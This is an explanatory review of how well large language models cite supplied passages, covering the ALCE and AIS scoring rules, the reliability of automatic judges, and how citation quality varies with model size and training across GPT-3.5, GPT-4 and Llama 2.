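# Can large language models attribute their own answers to supplied documents, and how does attribution quality vary with model size?

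## What does it mean to attribute an answer to supplied documents, and how is it scored?

A large language model writes text using patterns it learned from very large collections of writing, and its wrong answers usually read as smoothly as its right ones. One way to make the answers checkable is to give the model documents along with the question and ask it to name the passages that support each statement in its answer. Naming these passages is called *attribution*. A reader who doubts a statement can then read one short passage instead of searching for evidence.

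The field is young and its terminology is inconsistent. Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025), in *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, reviewed 134 papers and found that 75% describe the work as citing, 62% as attributing and 13% as quoting, with some using more than one term. The number of papers they counted rose from 28 for 2023 to 96 for 2024.

### From numbered passages to a cited answer

The prompt usually contains a question and several numbered passages of text, and the model writes an answer with passage numbers after each statement. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) turned this set-up into a public benchmark, ALCE (Automatic LLMs' Citation Evaluation), and later studies still borrow its conventions. Each ALCE passage is 100 words long, so a person can check it quickly, whereas Bing Chat at the time cited whole web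 pages. Each sentence counts as a statement, except when the answer is a list, where each item counts as one. A statement can have up to three citations. The prompt begins with an instruction to write an accurate and concise answer, and two finished examples show the model the format.

The input is a question $q$ and a set of passages $\mathcal{D}$. The output is a sequence of statements $s_1, \dots, s_n$, and each statement $s_i$ comes with a list $C_i$ of passages from $\mathcal{D}$. Scoring consists of comparing each $s_i$ with its $C_i$.

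The passages can reach the prompt in two ways. A user may paste them in, which Schreieder and colleagues call in-context attribution, or a search program may fetch them just before the model writes. This makes little difference to the model, which receives a block of text either way, but it affects the scores because a search program can miss relevant passages. For ALCE's ASQA questions (ambiguous factual questions with several short answers), the top five passages from the search contained only 56.8% of those short answers. The model then has to leave out the missing answers or supply them from memory, in which case it cannot properly cite them.

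There are three ways to get the citations, which Buchmann and Gurevych (2025), in *Citation Failure*, set side by side:

- **Choosing evidence first.** The model picks out the pieces of text it will rely on and only then writes, so that each part of the answer has its evidence before it exists.
- **Citing while writing.** The model produces the answer and the passage numbers in one pass.
- **Citing afterwards.** The answer comes first, without citations. In a later step a language model, or a search program that matches texts by similarity, looks for passages that support each statement.

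Citing while writing needs one run of the model. The other two usually need several, unless a search program does the matching afterwards, which takes little compute but relies on a much smaller model. Papers label these methods inconsistently. *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (Qian, Fan and colleagues, 2024) uses "pre-hoc" for citing while writing, whereas Schreieder and colleagues use it for any method that fetches passages before the answer exists.

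Citing supplied passages is a different task from recalling references from memory, where models regularly invent sources. Li, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Large Language Models Attribution*, relay an early finding that only 14% of the references ChatGPT suggested existed. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, looked up 69,557 references from ten commercial models in scholarly databases. The share without a confirmed match ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5, though a spot check found that about a tenth of the unmatched references were real. A model that cites by number from a list in its prompt has little opportunity to invent sources, and it typically errs by citing the wrong passage or too few passages.

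Attribution also concerns the passages that support an answer, which need not be the ones that caused the model to write it.

### Model size, and what else differs between models

A model's size is usually measured by its parameter count, the number of learned weights it contains. Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, came in versions with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters (written 7B, 13B and 70B). A model with more parameters needs more computation for every word and can store more of the information it learned in training. Whether it also cites better has to be measured, and this is easy to get wrong because models that differ in size often differ in other ways too.

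The most important of these is the difference between base models and chat models. A base model has only learned to continue text, and a chat model is a base model that its developers trained further to follow instructions. This training matters because models are asked to cite through an instruction, such as "put the passage number after each sentence". Gao and colleagues noticed that the original LLaMA base models could copy facts out of the passages but cited the wrong ones or did not cite at all, while versions with instruction training did considerably better. Comparing a 7B chat model with a 70B base model would therefore mostly measure the effect of the extra training rather than the effect of size.

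Closed models, which customers can use only through the developer's own service, often have no published parameter count. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size from its 2023 technical report, citing competition and safety. A label such as "mini" indicates only that a model is smaller or cheaper. Clean evidence on the effect of size therefore has to come from families of open models, whose developers publish both the weights and the parameter counts. Of the 18 models that Buchmann and Gurevych tested, 16 have public parameter counts, ranging from 0.6B to 120B. The exceptions are GPT-5-Mini and GPT-5.2.

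### "According to the source, this is true"

Most of the scoring is based on a standard called Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS), which defines when passages support a statement. Google researchers Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) proposed it in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*. A statement $s$, read at time $t$, is attributable to a set of passages $P$ if an ordinary reader would agree, with a chosen level of confidence, to the sentence "According to $P$, $s$", with $s$ understood as of time $t$.

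Their running example uses a passage that gives George Harrison's birth date (25 February 1943) and the release date of his first solo album, *Wonderwall Music* (November 1968). The statement is that Harrison was 25 years old when the album came out. The passage doesn't give his age, but the statement passes because it is natural to say that, according to this passage, he was 25. Support may involve some reasoning, here a subtraction.

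The time $t$ is needed for statements like "George Harrison died over 15 years ago", whose truth depends on when they are read. Many sentences also make no sense without context. To interpret "He was 25 years old", a reader must know who "he" is and which moment is meant. Rashkin and colleagues have annotators judge the sentence with these details filled in, which they call its *explicature*, a term from linguistics. Annotators first decide whether they can understand the sentence, and only then whether the source supports it.

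How much a reader may add from general knowledge is less settled. In one of their hard cases, the source gives the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and the statement to be checked is that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy lasts 558 minutes. The sum is right, but the reader has to know that these three films make up the trilogy, and some readers will not. In their trials on dialogue, summaries and descriptions of tables, trained annotators reached moderate to high agreement, which is decent for a judgement of this kind, though they did not always agree.

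AIS measures whether the supplied documents support a statement, not whether the statement is true. A statement that repeats a wrong birth date from a passage passes, while a true fact that the model adds from memory fails if no passage contains it. Rashkin and colleagues intended this, and treat source quality as a separate measurement. High attribution scores are therefore good evidence that an answer can be checked, but they are evidence that it is correct only to the extent that the documents are correct.

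### ALCE's recall and precision

Having people apply the "according to" test is slow and hard for other researchers to repeat. Gao and colleagues replace the human reader with an entailment model, which decides whether one text (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis). Their model, TRUE, has 11 billion parameters and was trained on six public collections of such text pairs. Its output, $\phi(\text{premise}, \text{hypothesis})$, is 1 if the premise implies the hypothesis and 0 otherwise.

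Citation recall looks at a statement and all its citations together. It is 1 if there is at least one citation and the cited passages, joined into a single text, entail the statement:

$$\text{recall}(s_i) = 1 \iff C_i \neq \emptyset \ \text{ and } \ \phi(\text{concat}(C_i),\, s_i) = 1.$$

A statement without full support has a recall of 0, even if part of it is supported. An answer's recall is the average over its statements.

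Citation precision looks at citations one by one, and starts from a definition of a useless one. A citation $c$ in $C_i$ is *irrelevant* if it does not entail the statement by itself and the other citations still entail the statement without it:

$$\phi(c,\, s_i) = 0 \ \text{ and } \ \phi(\text{concat}(C_i \setminus \{c\}),\, s_i) = 1.$$

A citation gets precision 1 if its statement has recall 1 and the citation is not irrelevant, and 0 otherwise. An answer's precision is the average over its citations. Many papers combine precision and recall into citation F1, their harmonic mean, which is high only when both are high.

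The precision rule is lenient about redundant citations. If three passages each contain the whole fact and the model cites all three, none counts as irrelevant, because each entails the statement on its own. Gao and colleagues intended this, since careful writers often give more than one source and readers may appreciate it, for example in medical advice. But the rule is harsh when a statement lacks full support, because the condition on recall then gives every citation attached to it a score of 0, including the good ones. The condition is needed because if the full set of citations does not entail the statement, it makes no sense to test whether the set still would with one removed.

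Citation scores are also easy to game. Gao and colleagues tried returning the top search result as the answer, with a citation to itself, and scored 99.4 out of 100 on both citation measures. Returning only its first two sentences scored 98.7. These tricks did worse on the other two things ALCE measures, fluency and correctness. The whole passage scored 20.8 for fluency, against 66.6 for ChatGPT's answers, and the two-sentence version contained 18.9% of the expected short answers, against ChatGPT's 40.4%. Without some measure of answer quality, a citation score can favor a model that says very little.

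### A worked example

Suppose the facts about George Harrison are in separate passages. Passage 4 has his birth date, passage 5 has the release date of *Wonderwall Music*, and passage 2 is about the Beatles' recording studio. The statement is again that he was 25 when his first solo album came out, so it needs both passages 4 and 5 to support it. Assume a perfect entailment model.

Say the model cites passages 2, 4 and 5 for a statement. Together they entail the statement, so ALCE's recall is 1. Passage 2 does not entail the statement alone, and passages 4 and 5 entail it without passage 2, so passage 2 is irrelevant and scores 0 for precision. Passage 4 does not entail the statement alone either, but passages 2 and 5 do not entail it without passage 4, so passage 4 scores 1. Passage 5 scores 1 for the same reason, which makes precision 2/3.

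If the model cites only passage 4, recall is 0 because the passage gives a birth date but no release date, and the age at release depends on both. Precision is also 0 because it requires a recall of 1, even though passage 4 is one of the two passages the statement needs.

The main alternative is to score citations against a fixed list of correct passages that comes with the dataset, here passages 4 and 5. Recall is the share of the list that the model cited, and precision is the share of the model's citations that are on the list. This method doesn't use an entailment model.

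| The model cites | Scoring | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 4 and 5 | ALCE | 1 | 2/3 | 0.80 |
| 2, 4 and 5 | Fixed list | 1 | 2/3 | 0.80 |
| only 4 | ALCE | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| only 4 | Fixed list | 1/2 | 1 | 0.67 |

The two methods give the same scores when an answer has one citation too many, but when it has one too few, precision is 0 under ALCE and 1 under the fixed list. Low precision in a study that uses ALCE's rules can therefore mean that the model cites too little or too much, because a missing passage lowers the precision of the citations that are there. To tell which error a model makes, a study also has to look at the number of citations or use a fixed list.

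Fixed lists also have a weakness: they can penalize valid citations to passages their makers missed. If passage 2 in the example also contained Harrison's birth date, any reader would accept citations to passages 2 and 5. ALCE would score these citations at 1 for both recall and precision. Scoring against the fixed list would give 1/2 for both, because its makers listed passage 4 instead of passage 2.

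### How far the automatic judges can be trusted

Gao and colleagues checked ALCE against human raters, using three systems' answers to 100 randomly chosen ASQA and ELI5 questions (ELI5 contains why and how questions from Reddit). For recall, the raters saw a sentence with all its cited passages and decided whether the passages fully supported it. ALCE matched the human verdicts 85.1% of the time on recall and 77.6% on precision. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and has a maximum of 1, was 0.698 for recall and 0.525 for precision, conventionally labeled substantial and moderate agreement.

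Errors on single sentences partly cancel when averaged, so the human and ALCE average scores were closer than these figures might suggest. For ChatGPT on ASQA, recall was 74.7 by human judgment and 75.3 by ALCE. For Vicuna-13B, an open chat model, it was 51.6 by human judgment and 50.3 by ALCE. The three systems ranked in the same order under both. Readers can put some trust in a twenty-point gap between two models in an ALCE table, but less in a gap of two or three points.

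One of the three systems shows how this can fail. It had ChatGPT write four answers to each question and kept the one with the best ALCE recall. On ASQA, its recall was 83.9 when scored by ALCE and 79.3 when scored by human raters. The raters also scored it higher than plain ChatGPT, which they put at 74.7, but the improvement measured by ALCE was nearly twice as large. The same caution applies to any method that uses an entailment model to pick citations or train a model to produce them, and then reports scores from that same entailment model.

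ALCE's scoring is weakest at detecting irrelevant citations. It flagged 75.6% of the citations that people considered irrelevant, but people considered only 66.1% of all the citations it flagged irrelevant. Gao and colleagues attribute this to partial support. Their entailment model can only output yes or no, and it outputs "no" when a passage supports half of a statement. Human raters could also choose "partially supports", which counted in a citation's favour if the statement as a whole had full support.

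Qian and colleagues object more broadly that ALCE penalises some answers for things that are not faults. The first is leaving a sentence uncited when it needs no citation, like "Next, I will answer the question from the following aspects". ALCE gives such sentences a recall of 0. Gao and colleagues had noticed this too, but judged such sentences too rare to matter. Qian and colleagues exclude a statement from the average if it has no citation and the supplied passages together do not entail it. This raises GPT-3.5's recall on ELI5 slightly, from 23.33 to 25.01. However, the revised rule also excludes uncited sentences that the model made up, because the passages do not support those either. Qian and colleagues do not discuss this effect.

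The other half of the objection concerns passages that repeat each other. In the Harrison example, suppose passage 2 again contains the birth date and the model cites 2, 4 and 5. Passages 4 and 5 suffice without 2, and passages 2 and 5 suffice without 4, so ALCE marks both 2 and 4 as irrelevant. Precision falls to 1/3, even though every citation contributes something. This happens only when each duplicate supports just part of the statement, because a passage that entails the whole statement alone counts as relevant. Qian and colleagues count a citation as relevant if it entails the statement alone, or if it completes a group of other citations that could not support the statement without it. By that rule all three citations are relevant and precision is 1.

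Their results suggest that the choice of rule can matter a lot. GPT-3.5's precision on ELI5 rises from 24.87 to 47.24 when they score the same answers by the revised rules. Most changes are much smaller, though, and some scores fall. On WebGLM-QA, another set of long-form questions, precision falls for all six of their fine-tuned models, with Llama 2 13B dropping from 82.92 to 78.21. The revised rule, as described, should never lower precision, because every citation that passes ALCE's test also passes the revised one. Such a citation either entails the statement alone or completes a set that doesn't entail it otherwise. Some step in the calculation must therefore differ from the description. The logical point about duplicates still holds, but the rise from 24.87 to 47.24 is a poor estimate of how often duplicates matter.

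### Judges on harder cases

Gao and colleagues note that ALCE does not cover multi-hop questions, whose answers require linking facts from two or more passages, so its validation does not extend to them. Automatic judges are likely to be less reliable on these questions. Buchmann and Gurevych write that the judges' accuracy can fall to about 50% in complex cases. That figure, which needs some explanation, comes from *Can LLMs Evaluate Complex Attribution in QA?* by Hu, Chen and colleagues (2024).

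Hu and colleagues built a test of 161,174 examples from Freebase, a large database of facts. In each example, a judge sees a question, an answer and some passages, and labels the passages as fully supporting the answer, partially supporting it, contradicting it or irrelevant to it. To make the examples, they started with questions for which they knew the exact facts that lead to the answer. ChatGPT rewrote those facts as short passages for the full-support cases. For partial support they deleted one of the facts, for contradiction they swapped the answer for another name of the same type, and for irrelevance they used facts about something else. The examples also differ in how the facts combine. In some, a single citation is enough. In others, the facts form a chain (concatenation), or several facts each narrow down the same answer (intersection).

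With a few examples in its prompt, GPT-4 had a micro-F1 of 0.745 on single citations, 0.492 on chains and 0.473 on intersections. Micro-F1 equals plain accuracy when every case gets exactly one label. The "near 50%" refers to the last two scores, which are well above chance because random guessing among four labels would get about 25%. In the same setting, Qwen-2.5 14B, a far smaller open model, did better than GPT-4 on chains (0.656) and intersections (0.638), although GPT-4 was ahead overall, at 0.680 against 0.646.

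Partial support was the hardest label to judge. In one example, the answer says that Heath Ledger plays Patrick in *10 Things I Hate About You*, but the cited text only lists Ledger among the film's stars and never mentions Patrick. Judges tended to label such cases as full support, apparently because the right names appear in both texts. Without special training, no judge scored above 0.52 F1 on this label. In a separate check on 200 partially supported answers, human annotators found 58% of the individual facts supported. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 overestimated this share at 84% and 93%, while AutoIS, an entailment judge from the same TRUE project as ALCE's, underestimated it at 44%. So the bias depends on the kind of judge, and two studies that use different judges can report different citation quality for equally good citations.

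Training helps, but the gain was far smaller on real answers. Models of 7 to 13 billion parameters that Hu and colleagues trained on their own data scored above 0.9 overall on held-out examples, and between 0.82 and 0.85 on chains. To test real answers, they labelled 215 examples from ALCE by hand. AutoIS scored 0.54 at telling supported statements from unsupported ones, which is close to chance with two labels. A model of the same type with their training scored 0.63.

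That is hard to reconcile with the 85.1% that Gao and colleagues measured for a closely related judge on the same benchmark. The samples, annotators and labelling instructions all differed, and 215 examples is not many. Hu and colleagues' sample may also have included more borderline cases. It is probably safest to assume that 85% holds for typical ALCE answers, where most statements rest on one passage, but not for statements with more complicated support. The judges are also models from 2022 to 2024, several generations behind those of late 2026. Their error rates are useful for deciding how much to trust the published scores, but they are a poor guide to how well a current model would do the job.

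Buchmann and Gurevych responded by avoiding judges where they could. Their benchmark uses questions with a known answer and a fixed list of correct passages, and they score citations only when the model answers correctly. One example is a question about the date of a coup in the capital of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. One document identifies Kinshasa as the capital, and another describes a coup there on 28 March 2004. If the model answers "1960", the answer is wrong and no passage could support it. If the model answers correctly but cites only the report of the coup, the error is in the citation, which omits the document about the capital. ALCE's recall is 0 in both cases.

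This works for short factual answers, because someone can write down in advance the correct answer and the passages that prove it. Summaries and free-form answers rarely come with such a complete list. For summaries of government reports and questions about scientific articles, Buchmann and Gurevych went back to automatic judges, which were a little over 75% accurate on those texts.

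## How well did GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 cite passages in 2023?

Gao and colleagues used ALCE to test OpenAI's GPT-3.5 (labelled "ChatGPT" in their tables) and GPT-4, Meta's Llama 2 chat models, and several open models built on the original LLaMA. These 2023 models are several generations behind those of late 2026, but researchers still use their scores as a baseline. For example, *FineRef* (2026) compares its method for correcting citation errors with the 2023 results for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

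### Three sets of questions

The ASQA question "When did the US break away from England?" could refer to the declaration of independence in July 1776 or the Treaty of Paris in September 1783, and a good answer gives both. QAMPARI questions have lists as answers, such as the films Gong Li has acted in, with an average of 13 correct items per question. ELI5 includes questions such as how student loans affect getting a mortgage. Human answers to ELI5 questions average 131 words, about twice the length of those for ASQA.

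Gao and colleagues say they drew 1,000 questions at random from each source, but the ASQA set that later researchers use has 948, according to Qian and colleagues and to *CAGE* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026). For ASQA and QAMPARI, a search program picked from 21 million passages cut from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. For ELI5, a simpler program that matches keywords searched 899 million passages from the open web.

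Gao and colleagues gave most models the top five passages, two worked examples, and an instruction to cite no more passages than a sentence needs. The original LLaMA models and their descendants could take in only about 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words), so they got three passages and a shorter instruction. The researchers ran most models three times with different worked examples and averaged the scores. They ran GPT-4 only once because of the cost, so we don't know how much its scores would vary between runs.

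Each cell below gives citation recall, then citation precision, out of 100.

| Model | Passages | ASQA | QAMPARI | ELI5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 13B (base) | 3 | 10.6 / 15.4 | 6.7 / 7.1 | 3.1 / 5.3 |
| Vicuna 13B | 3 | 51.1 / 50.1 | 12.5 / 13.4 | 15.6 / 19.6 |
| Llama 2 Chat 7B | 5 | 50.9 / 47.5 | 10.6 / 10.9 | 19.8 / 15.0 |
| Llama 2 Chat 13B | 5 | 38.4 / 39.4 | 9.6 / 9.7 | 17.3 / 15.8 |
| Llama 2 Chat 70B | 5 | 62.9 / 61.3 | 15.1 / 15.6 | 38.3 / 37.9 |
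| GPT-3.5 | 5 | 73.6 / 72.5 | 20.5 / 20.9 | 51.1 / 50.0 |
| GPT-4 | 5 | 68.5 / 75.6 | 25.9 / 27.0 | 44.0 / 50.1 |

GPT-3.5's cited passages fully supported about three-quarters of its statements on ASQA, about half on ELI5 and a fifth on QAMPARI.

### Llama 2 at 7B, 13B and 70B

Going from 13B to 70B raised recall by 24.5 points on ASQA and 21 points on ELI5, and precision by about 22 points on both. Scores on QAMPARI rose by less than six points, from a much lower start. These gains are much larger than the variation between runs. On their own, they would suggest that citation improves steadily with size.

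The 7B model spoils that picture, because it beat the 13B model on ASQA by 12.5 points of recall. The 13B model's recall varied a lot between runs (a standard deviation of 5.9 points), so this could have been bad luck. But Huang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Fine-Grained Grounded Citations for Attributed Large Language Models*, ran the benchmark again and found the same dip. They also tested the Llama 2 base models:

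| Size | Base, ASQA | Chat, ASQA | Chat, ELI5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 17.2 / 17.9 | 56.0 / 51.7 | 19.9 / 15.5 |
| 13B | 16.5 / 19.0 | 37.2 / 38.2 | 16.5 / 16.1 |
| 70B | 44.2 / 44.8 | 60.2 / 61.2 | 36.6 / 36.6 |

The base models show no such dip. The 7B and 13B versions score about the same, and the 70B version scores far higher. Vicuna v1.5, a chat model that other developers trained from Llama 2, doesn't dip either. Its ASQA recall is 48.4 at 7B and 51.9 at 13B. So something in Meta's chat training of the 13B model, rather than its size, probably caused the dip. The problem also seems specific to citing, because in Gao and colleagues' runs the 13B chat model's answers contained slightly more of the expected short answers than the 7B model's (35.2% against 33.9%).

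The apparent benefit of size therefore depends on which small model is the baseline. From 7B to 70B, ASQA recall rose by 12 points in the original experiment and by 4 in the rerun. On ELI5, which calls for harder, longer answers, recall nearly doubled in both.

Llama 2 Chat 70B's results also show that a model can match others at finding facts but be worse at citing them. Its ASQA answers contained 41.5% of the expected short answers, about the same as GPT-4 (41.3%) and GPT-3.5 (40.4%), but its citation recall was nearly 11 points below GPT-3.5's.

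### Training at equal size

Vicuna 13B is the original LLaMA 13B with further training on conversations. Both models were given three passages and the short instruction, so their results are fairly comparable. The training raised ASQA recall from 10.6 to 51.1 and precision from 15.4 to 50.1, a larger gain than any from increasing model size within Llama 2.

The same thing happened at other sizes. Among the original LLaMA base models, recall on ASQA rose with size, from 6.2 at 7B to 10.6 at 13B and 19.5 at 33B. But Vicuna 7B, an instruction-trained version of LLaMA 7B, reached 40.3 with about a fifth of the parameters of the 33B base model. The kind of training mattered too, since Alpaca 7B, which was also instruction-trained from LLaMA 7B, only reached 12.3.

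In Huang and colleagues' results for Llama 2, Meta's chat training added 39 points of ASQA recall at 7B, 21 at 13B and 16 at 70B. The 7B chat model scored 56.0, well above the 70B base model's 44.2.

Training a model specifically to cite closed even more of the gap. Huang and colleagues trained the Llama 2 7B base model on about 8,000 questions with cited answers that ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) had written. The model's ASQA scores rose from 17.2 / 17.9 to 67.7 / 63.7, and it beat Llama 2 Chat 70B on all three question sets. It still trailed GPT-3.5 on ASQA and ELI5.

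But that kind of training doesn't always carry over to new questions. Qian and colleagues trained six open models on another set of cited answers, WebGLM-QA, and tested them on ASQA. The two Llama 2 models improved greatly, but the other four, which could already cite fairly well, got worse.

### GPT-4 against GPT-3.5

GPT-4 was generally the stronger model, and its answers were slightly more correct than GPT-3.5's on all three datasets, but its citations were not consistently better. On ASQA with five passages, GPT-4 had higher citation precision (75.6 against 72.5) but lower recall (68.5 against 73.6). On ELI5, its precision was the same and its recall was seven points lower. It led on both measures only on QAMPARI. Citation F1 works out at 71.9 for GPT-4 and 73.0 for GPT-3.5 on ASQA, and at 46.9 and 50.5 on ELI5.

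The way ALCE calculates its averages gives a hint about the lower recall. An uncited sentence lowers recall but has no effect on precision. If every sentence had the same number of citations, precision could never be higher than recall. GPT-4's precision was seven points higher on ASQA, so it probably left more sentences uncited than GPT-3.5 did. (The same gap could arise if its well-supported sentences had more citations than its unsupported ones.)

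A side experiment with GPT-3.5 fits this explanation. It used a short instruction that omits the full version's requirement to always cite for any factual claim. With the short instruction, GPT-3.5's recall on ASQA fell from 73.6 to 69.6, while its precision stayed about the same, at 73.2. This pattern is close to GPT-4's. Part of the difference between the two models may therefore come from how consistently they followed the requirement to cite every factual claim, rather than from how well they matched passages to statements.

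I would not read much into the exact gaps. GPT-3.5's recall on ELI5 varied between runs with a standard deviation of 4.2 points, and GPT-4 was run only once. A version of GPT-3.5 with a 16,000-token context window scored 76.2 / 76.5 on ASQA with the same five passages, beating GPT-4 on both measures. Its answers were shorter (an average of 25 words, against GPT-4's 32) and contained fewer of the expected facts. On ELI5, its recall matched GPT-4's, but its precision was six points lower.

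### What more passages do

The long-context version of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could both take in more than five passages, so Gao and colleagues tried ten and twenty.

| Model | Passages | ASQA | QAMPARI | ELI5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (16K) | 5 | 76.2 / 76.5 | 20.7 / 21.2 | 44.6 / 44.1 |
| GPT-3.5 (16K) | 10 | 75.3 / 75.0 | 21.6 / 22.0 | 45.5 / 43.3 |
| GPT-3.5 (16K) | 20 | 73.7 / 73.5 | 19.4 / 19.7 | 43.4 / 40.9 |
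| GPT-4 | 5 | 68.5 / 75.6 | 25.9 / 27.0 | 44.0 / 50.1 |
| GPT-4 | 10 | 72.0 / 75.5 | 26.2 / 27.2 | 49.5 / 54.2 |
| GPT-4 | 20 | 73.0 / 76.5 | 27.4 / 28.5 | 48.5 / 53.4 |

Supplying more passages makes it more likely that the needed evidence is included, but it also adds irrelevant text and gives the model more passages to choose between. For GPT-4, the benefit outweighed the drawbacks. Going from five passages to twenty raised its recall by 4.5 points on both ASQA and ELI5, though on ELI5 the whole gain came between five and ten passages. GPT-3.5's recall ended slightly lower. These are single runs, so differences of a point or two mean little, but GPT-4 improved and GPT-3.5 declined on all three datasets.

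Even GPT-4 used only a small part of the extra evidence. On ASQA, going from five passages to twenty raised the share of expected short answers that appeared in the prompt by 13.5 points, to 70.3%, but raised the share that appeared in GPT-4's responses by only 3.1 points, from 41.3% to 44.4%.

The standard GPT-3.5 did much better with three passages than with one. Its recall on ASQA rose from 56.0 to 72.8, and reached 73.6 with five. Gao and colleagues also fitted ten passages into its smaller context window by summarizing them first. The answers became a little more correct, but recall fell to 68.9 and precision to 61.8, which they put down to details lost in the summaries.

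### Poor retrieval on QAMPARI and ELI5

The models score low on QAMPARI and ELI5 partly because the passages the search program retrieves often lack the answer, and a model may then answer from memory.

One of the paper's sample answers shows this. The ELI5 question is why raw cookie dough carries a risk of salmonella when a product called Cookie Dough Bites is fine. The five passages discuss raw eggs and raw flour, and none mentions Cookie Dough Bites. The answer still says the product is safe because its makers use pasteurized egg and heat-treated flour, and cites passages 2 and 3. Passage 2 is about a warning against raw dough, and passage 3 is about a parent who bakes with pasteurized eggs. None of the five passages mentions heat-treated flour. The explanation also differs from the reference answer, which says the product contains no eggs.

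Cases like this must be common on ELI5. Gao and colleagues checked the passages against three claims taken from each question's reference answer, and the top five passages supported only 9.6% of the claims. GPT-3.5's answers contained 12.0% of them, so some must have come from the model's memory. The 9.6% probably understates how well the search worked, since a "why" question can have several good answers and the reference is just one of them. But Yan and colleagues class only 207 of the 1,000 ELI5 questions as answerable from the supplied passages, compared with 610 of the 948 ASQA questions.

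To see how much better retrieval would help, Gao and colleagues searched the top 100 results for the five passages that together covered the most expected answers, and gave those to GPT-3.5. The middle columns show how much of the expected content the passages contained. (For QAMPARI, five correct items count as full coverage.)

| Question set | Coverage, top five | Coverage, best five | GPT-3.5 citations, top five | GPT-3.5 citations, best five |
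|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA | 56.8% | 78.4% | 73.6 / 72.5 | 74.5 / 72.7 |
| QAMPARI | 31.6% | 65.6% | 20.5 / 20.9 | 24.1 / 24.6 |
| ELI5 | 9.6% | 31.8% | 51.1 / 50.0 | 57.8 / 56.0 |

Better passages raised recall by 6.7 points on ELI5 and 3.6 on QAMPARI, and made almost no difference on ASQA. Correctness improved much more, rising from 12.0% to 21.3% on ELI5. Poor retrieval therefore explains some of the low citation scores on ELI5 and QAMPARI, but not most of the gap between their scores and ASQA's. Even the best five passages cover less than a third of the expected claims on ELI5, so a better search of the whole web might help more than these passages did.

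The QAMPARI results are harder to explain. With the best passages, 36.9% of the items GPT-3.5 listed were correct, but only 24.1% had a citation that passed ALCE's check. At least a third of the correct items therefore failed the citation check. GPT-3.5 may have cited the wrong passages for them, or the entailment model may have misjudged short list items. The human check of ALCE's scoring covered ASQA and ELI5 but not QAMPARI, so it doesn't show which explanation is right, and I would put less weight on QAMPARI's absolute scores.

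### How far the scores depend on the prompt

Qian and colleagues also tested Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 on ASQA with the best five passages, and got much lower scores under ALCE's own scoring rules. GPT-3.5 scored 52.6 / 51.9, compared with 74.5 / 72.7 originally. Llama 2 Chat 7B scored 19.8 / 33.5, compared with 50.9 / 47.5 with ordinary passages. The 13B model also scored poorly, at 22.3 / 36.9, though this time it was slightly ahead of the 7B model.

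The two experiments differ in several ways, including the version of GPT-3.5. Qian and colleagues suspect that their worked examples caused the difference in scores, because they used the same two examples for every question set and GPT-3.5 did well on another set, WebGLM-QA. The 22-point difference in GPT-3.5's recall is twice the gap between GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 Chat 70B in the original table. Scores from two papers are not safe to compare unless the prompts match, even when both use ALCE.

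In Qian and colleagues' experiment, which gave all the models the same prompt, Llama 3 8B scored 67.4 / 64.8 on ASQA, far higher than Llama 2 13B and also higher than GPT-3.5. Meta released Llama 3 8B in 2024, less than a year after Llama 2. Uncited claims have since become rare in the strongest models. In a test on clinical questions, *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) found a citation on 99.8% of GPT-5.4's claims and 97.9% of Claude Opus 5's. These figures include citations that don't support the claim.

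## Do models cite too many passages or too few?

Models do both, and the same model can do either, depending on the task. GPT-3.5 chose too many passages when researchers asked it to pick the evidence for a fact-check, but cited too few when asked for a concise answer from ten passages. ALCE scores don't clearly separate the two errors, since GPT-4's higher precision and lower recall there may only reflect uncited sentences. Scores against a fixed list of needed evidence are therefore more useful here.

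*Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences* (2026) cites earlier research finding that too few citations make claims harder to verify and erode trust, while too many can lower readers' satisfaction, slow them down and make their decisions less accurate. The study also compared people's and models' choices of which sentences should have a citation. Closed models picked sentences that Wikipedia labels "Citation needed" up to 27.4% more often than people did, and open models up to 19.5% more often.

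### Equal F1, opposite errors

Suppose a question needs four passages. Model A cites eight passages, including all four. Model B cites two, both of them needed.

| | Passages cited | Needed passages cited | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 8 | 4 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Model B | 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

A and B have the same F1, but A's reader has to read four useless passages, while B's reader isn't shown half of the evidence.

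The difference comes from how many citations each model gives. Let $r$ be the number of passages on the list, $k$ the number the model cites, and $h$ the number that are in both groups. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{h}{k}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{h}{r}, \qquad \frac{\text{recall}}{\text{precision}} = \frac{k}{r}.$$

Recall divided by precision is therefore the number of citations given for each one needed. It is 2 for model A and 1/2 for model B. The model cites more passages than the list contains when recall is higher than precision, and fewer when recall is lower. The ratio doesn't depend on how many of the citations are right. It is exact for a single answer or when researchers pool the citations from all answers before scoring, but it is only a rough guide when they score each answer separately and average the scores.

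The formula doesn't work for scores that, like ALCE's, calculate recall over sentences. The RAG Track at TREC, a long-running series of public evaluations of search technology, uses such scores. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a three-sentence answer. The first sentence has a citation that partly supports it (worth 0.5), the second has one that fully supports it (worth 1), and the third has none. Precision is 1.5 points divided by two citations, or 0.75, and recall is 1.5 points divided by three sentences, or 0.5.

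In the 2024 round, precision could hardly penalize overcitation, although Thakur and colleagues describe it as the measure that does. Systems could attach up to 20 passages to a sentence, but the judges read only the first because checking them all would have cost too much. A sentence with one good citation followed by 19 useless ones would have had a perfect score. Only the number of uncited sentences could make precision differ from recall.

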